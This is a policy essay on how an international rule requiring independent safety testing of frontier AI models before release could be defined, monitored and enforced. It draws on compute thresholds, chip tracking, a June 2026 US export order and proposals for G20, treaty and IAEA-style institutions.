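Consider one possible rule: no company may release a frontier model until independent testers have checked it for specified dangers, such as whether it helps an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Governments have not yet agreed on anything like this. Judging by the older cases, such a rule would be enforceable only under four conditions:

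1. The states that host frontier developers take part.
2. The duty is precise enough for everyone to tell what would break it.
3. Others can detect a breach.
4. Others can impose a cost on whoever commits it.

FATF's standards come closest to meeting all four, but even there the cost has never fallen on the United States.

### What the rule would have to specify

The rule first needs to define which models it covers. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁵ calculations. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), found that treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds, down to 10²¹.

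The choice of threshold determines how much governments would have to watch. Suppose an AI chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. At the EU's threshold, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

A cloud company would notice a customer who rented 10,000 chips for 29 days. A single chip could perform 10²¹ operations in that time, so governments would have to track individual chips to enforce a threshold that low.

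Any threshold also goes out of date. If better methods each year halved the compute needed for a given ability, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years. Heim and Koessler, two researchers cited in the review, want regulators to revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Treaties can't be amended that fast, so governments would have to let a technical body set the threshold, as G20 leaders did with bank capital requirements.

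Specifying the tests is harder. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, another researcher in the review, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help.

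Governments could start by requiring only that independent testers examine each model and publish the results. That duty would be precise, but a company could still release a model that had scored alarmingly high on a test of its ability to help make bioweapons. To prevent this, somebody would need the authority to block the release.

### Downloads, chips and a handful of companies

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the files they examined, and anyone could compare it with the published version and spot a breach within minutes. But developers lose control of the weights once they are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so no penalty would recall the copies already downloaded.

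Other companies keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet. Outsiders can't tell whether the company is running the same model that testers saw, so an inspector would need access to its computers. But a government can have the model switched off. Neither kind of check would cover a model used only inside a company's own laboratory, unless the rule applied to development as well as release.

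Even a willing American government might struggle to apply the rule to downloadable models. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating them.

Chips are much easier to control than software. Scholefield and colleagues describe several ways to find large training runs. Chip makers can report their sales, cloud companies can check who their customers are, and satellites and electricity data can reveal data centres. The review rates customs and financial records as the most feasible source of evidence and monitoring devices built into chips as the least feasible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think that auditors could verify limits on frontier development. As a penalty, suppliers can refuse hardware or cloud access to a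 developer that skips the tests.

The AI industry's concentration could help or hurt efforts to set safety rules. A rule that both the United States and China accepted would cover most frontier development, but either country could make it ineffective by refusing. Within those countries, a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it, as Chesterman (2026) emphasises in *Architecture Without an Architect*. International law reaches those companies only through their governments. But a regulator would have few companies to watch, as with the 29 most important banks.

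### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly one state can stop a frontier model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft gave officials 90 days' access to a model, which the final version cut to 30.

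Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

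On 26 June the department allowed selected partners to use Mythos again. It dropped the Anthropic order on 30 June, after the company agreed to add safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group, because the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a general launch of GPT-5.6 in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

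Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the reversal shows how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while other companies offer similar models. It may just as well show that the government had got the safeguards it wanted. Either way, a letter from one department took two models off the world market almost immediately, which no international forum could have done.

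The legal basis for the letter was uncertain. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The executive order also fell well short of a testing rule, because it did not specify for other developers which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed security agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. Because the benchmark is secret, foreign developers cannot prepare for it and foreign governments cannot check the results.

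The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, foreign institutes will not be able to test American models before release. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose position is friendlier to the technology industry, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

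National governments therefore hold the power to compel a frontier developer. An international rule would have to get the American and Chinese governments to use that power for a common purpose, and give others some way to respond if they did not.

### What each forum would need

| Forum | What it already has | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | The United States and several governments with testing institutes | China's participation, or a rule for Chinese models sold in G7 countries; a permanent technical body |
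| G20 | Both the United States and China | Consensus on a mandate; expert staff; a promise by members to keep untested models off their markets |
| OECD | Experience with treaties and peer review | China's participation; examiners who can test models; a penalty stronger than bad publicity |
| ITU | Both countries; a voluntary benchmark for AI models | Tests that American developers accept; national laws that require them |
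| UN General Assembly | Every UN member; the ability to adopt a treaty text by vote | American and Chinese ratification; an inspection agency |
| UN Security Council | Power to bind all states and impose sanctions | Agreement among the five permanent members, each of which could veto penalties against itself |

Staff and technical skill are easier to add than enforcement power. The G20 added them for banking within months, but none of the six forums has an obvious way to penalize the United States or China for a breach.

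### A G20 committee or a stability board

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies. It also mentions a plan by Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi to expand an existing body, the G20, by adding a committee to coordinate AI governance work that was scattered across many organisations. They chose the G20 because it brings together the largest economies and their political leaders.

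A coordinating committee cannot test a model or punish a developer, and the United States, which opposes new AI bodies, could block its creation. Supporters could reply that the committee would leave that work to specialists, as G20 leaders did with the bank capital rules.

A body modelled on the Financial Stability Board is an attractive option. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", inspired by the institutions that protect the financial system. For model testing, such a board would bring together officials from the national AI institutes to agree on tests, revise them often and review one another's work.

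Bank supervisors could already close a bank when the G20 asked them to write new rules, whereas most AI institutes test models only with the developer's consent. This difference in power is narrowing, since the European Commission can now act against developers under the AI Act and the US government has found a way to act without a new law. A board of this kind would probably keep the rule precise, but it would not stop an American delay from spreading to other members, as one did under Basel III.

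### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) propose making market access depend on compliance. In Scholefield and colleagues' summary, an International AI Organisation would set standards and certify countries rather than individual companies. To keep its certificate, a country would have to license firms that train large models and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Cloud companies could also refuse to serve unlicensed firms.

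The threat of losing access to certified countries could be substantial. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year in those countries, and the tests delay each new model by 30 days. Even if it earned nothing there during those 30 days, it would lose about $1.6 billion (30 ÷ 365 × $20 billion). The actual loss would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for its older models. Losing access would cost it the full $20 billion a year.

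But few countries could do without American models, and the United States could retaliate against those that excluded them, as it threatened to do over the minimum tax. Scholefield and colleagues expect certification to be a powerful incentive if the leading AI countries adopt it themselves. That is probably right for other countries, but it doesn't explain how the plan would bind the United States or China. Certification could still help if those two had already agreed, because companies could not avoid the tests by moving to a third country.

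The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept. But the same model can have both civilian and military uses, such as writing software for a shop and finding weaknesses in an enemy's network.

### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would pause the development of a model only if testers judged its risks unacceptable. It would work in stages:

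1. A network of national AI safety institutes sets a compute threshold and revises it as methods improve.
2. Developers above the threshold submit to tests during development, with examiners able to look inside the model.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government concerned must make the developer pause.
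5. Governments monitor chip sales, data centres and cloud customers to find anyone who is avoiding the system.

This proposal meets the four conditions most fully. Unlike a release rule, it would cover models still in the laboratory, and ideally military models too. According to the proposal, it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

Security would be a serious obstacle even if the United States and China both wanted to cooperate. Neither would let the other's officials look inside its best models, because an examiner could learn how to copy them. The review suggests that each institute test models from its own country and that the others recognise the results. China has no single official institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. Under this arrangement, each country would have to trust the other's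 reports on models developed there. Joint work on testing methods might build some of that trust. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Britain and the United States are close allies.

Scholefield and colleagues also concede that governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm. In the meantime, they want companies to report incidents and cloud providers to identify their customers. Chesterman goes further, arguing that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The G20's record in 2008 and 2009 supports that view but also shows the value of preparation. A draft treaty takes little work to write and could save months after a disaster, though it would not help if people could not recover from the first one.

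### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of them discuss the agency as a model. Supporters of this model like that one organisation combines safety standards, technical research and inspection.

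Critics reply that inspectors can count uranium but not software, that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology changes faster than an agency could. The nuclear agency has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. In a study that Hatz cites, Mauricio Baker proposes inspecting the chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement might be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

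That reply works for training runs but less well for finished models. Chips give off no radiation to detect, and a stolen or published model can spread without new training. An AI agency would therefore need to protect model weights as well as count chips.

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. China, for example, would have little reason to accept an agency that froze an American lead.

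### Making do with existing institutions

Some researchers think all these plans are unrealistic for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expect overlapping institutions in which different groups of states handle different problems. Huw Roberts and colleagues (2024) also prefer to strengthen existing bodies, with an expert group helping them share information and find common goals. Both compare AI with climate change, which is addressed through treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies and smaller clubs.

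This forecast has been accurate so far, as governments have kept producing voluntary texts and have not created a global agency. But it describes a weak way to enforce the testing rule, because a government that dislikes one forum's standard can endorse a softer one elsewhere, and adding more voluntary bodies does not create a penalty. The comparison with climate change is not encouraging either.

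The looser approach is most useful for developing tests and training examiners, which every other proposal depends on. Its defenders can point out that small groups can experiment, and that human rights law also began with wide participation and shallow commitments, though those commitments took decades to become a treaty.

### What the governments want

The United States opposes new international bodies partly because it is competing with China and partly because it distrusts the bodies. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 criticised international organisations for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and said Chinese companies had influenced some of their work. The complaint about vagueness is fair, as the G7's code shows. A security objection is also reasonable, since every additional foreign examiner might leak a model's secrets. But the June order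 weakens the claim that governments should leave frontier developers alone. The administration evidently accepts that some releases are too dangerous, and objects mainly to others having a say in the decision.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a China-led organisation with some foreign contributors, argues that AI risks cross borders and that no country can contain them alone. It criticises export controls as the product of a "zero-sum game mindset" and says they have not stopped AI from spreading. China would also benefit from a UN system, which would give it a say it lacks in the G7 and the OECD and might make American chip controls harder to defend.

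The UN's broad membership is a reason to use it, whatever China's motives are. According to a 2024 UN estimate quoted by Chesterman, only the seven G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while 100 other states belonged to none. But when UN members discussed AI governance that year, Chesterman writes, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution. Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI and had no obvious reason to play down the UN's prospects.

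The EU relies mainly on its AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine a model's developer and restrict the model's sale. The law largely leaves testing to developers, so the EU would have to tighten it to require independent tests before release. It could do so without American or Chinese consent, but it would risk American tariffs.

For Canada, Japan, Britain and other middle powers, the June order made access to frontier models as pressing a concern as safety. A government that depends on Washington for access is in a poor position to demand tests that Washington opposes. Together with the EU, these countries could require the same independent test before a model went on sale in any of their markets. A developer would find it much harder to give up all of those markets than one. The governments would have to be ready to go without the newest American models during a dispute.
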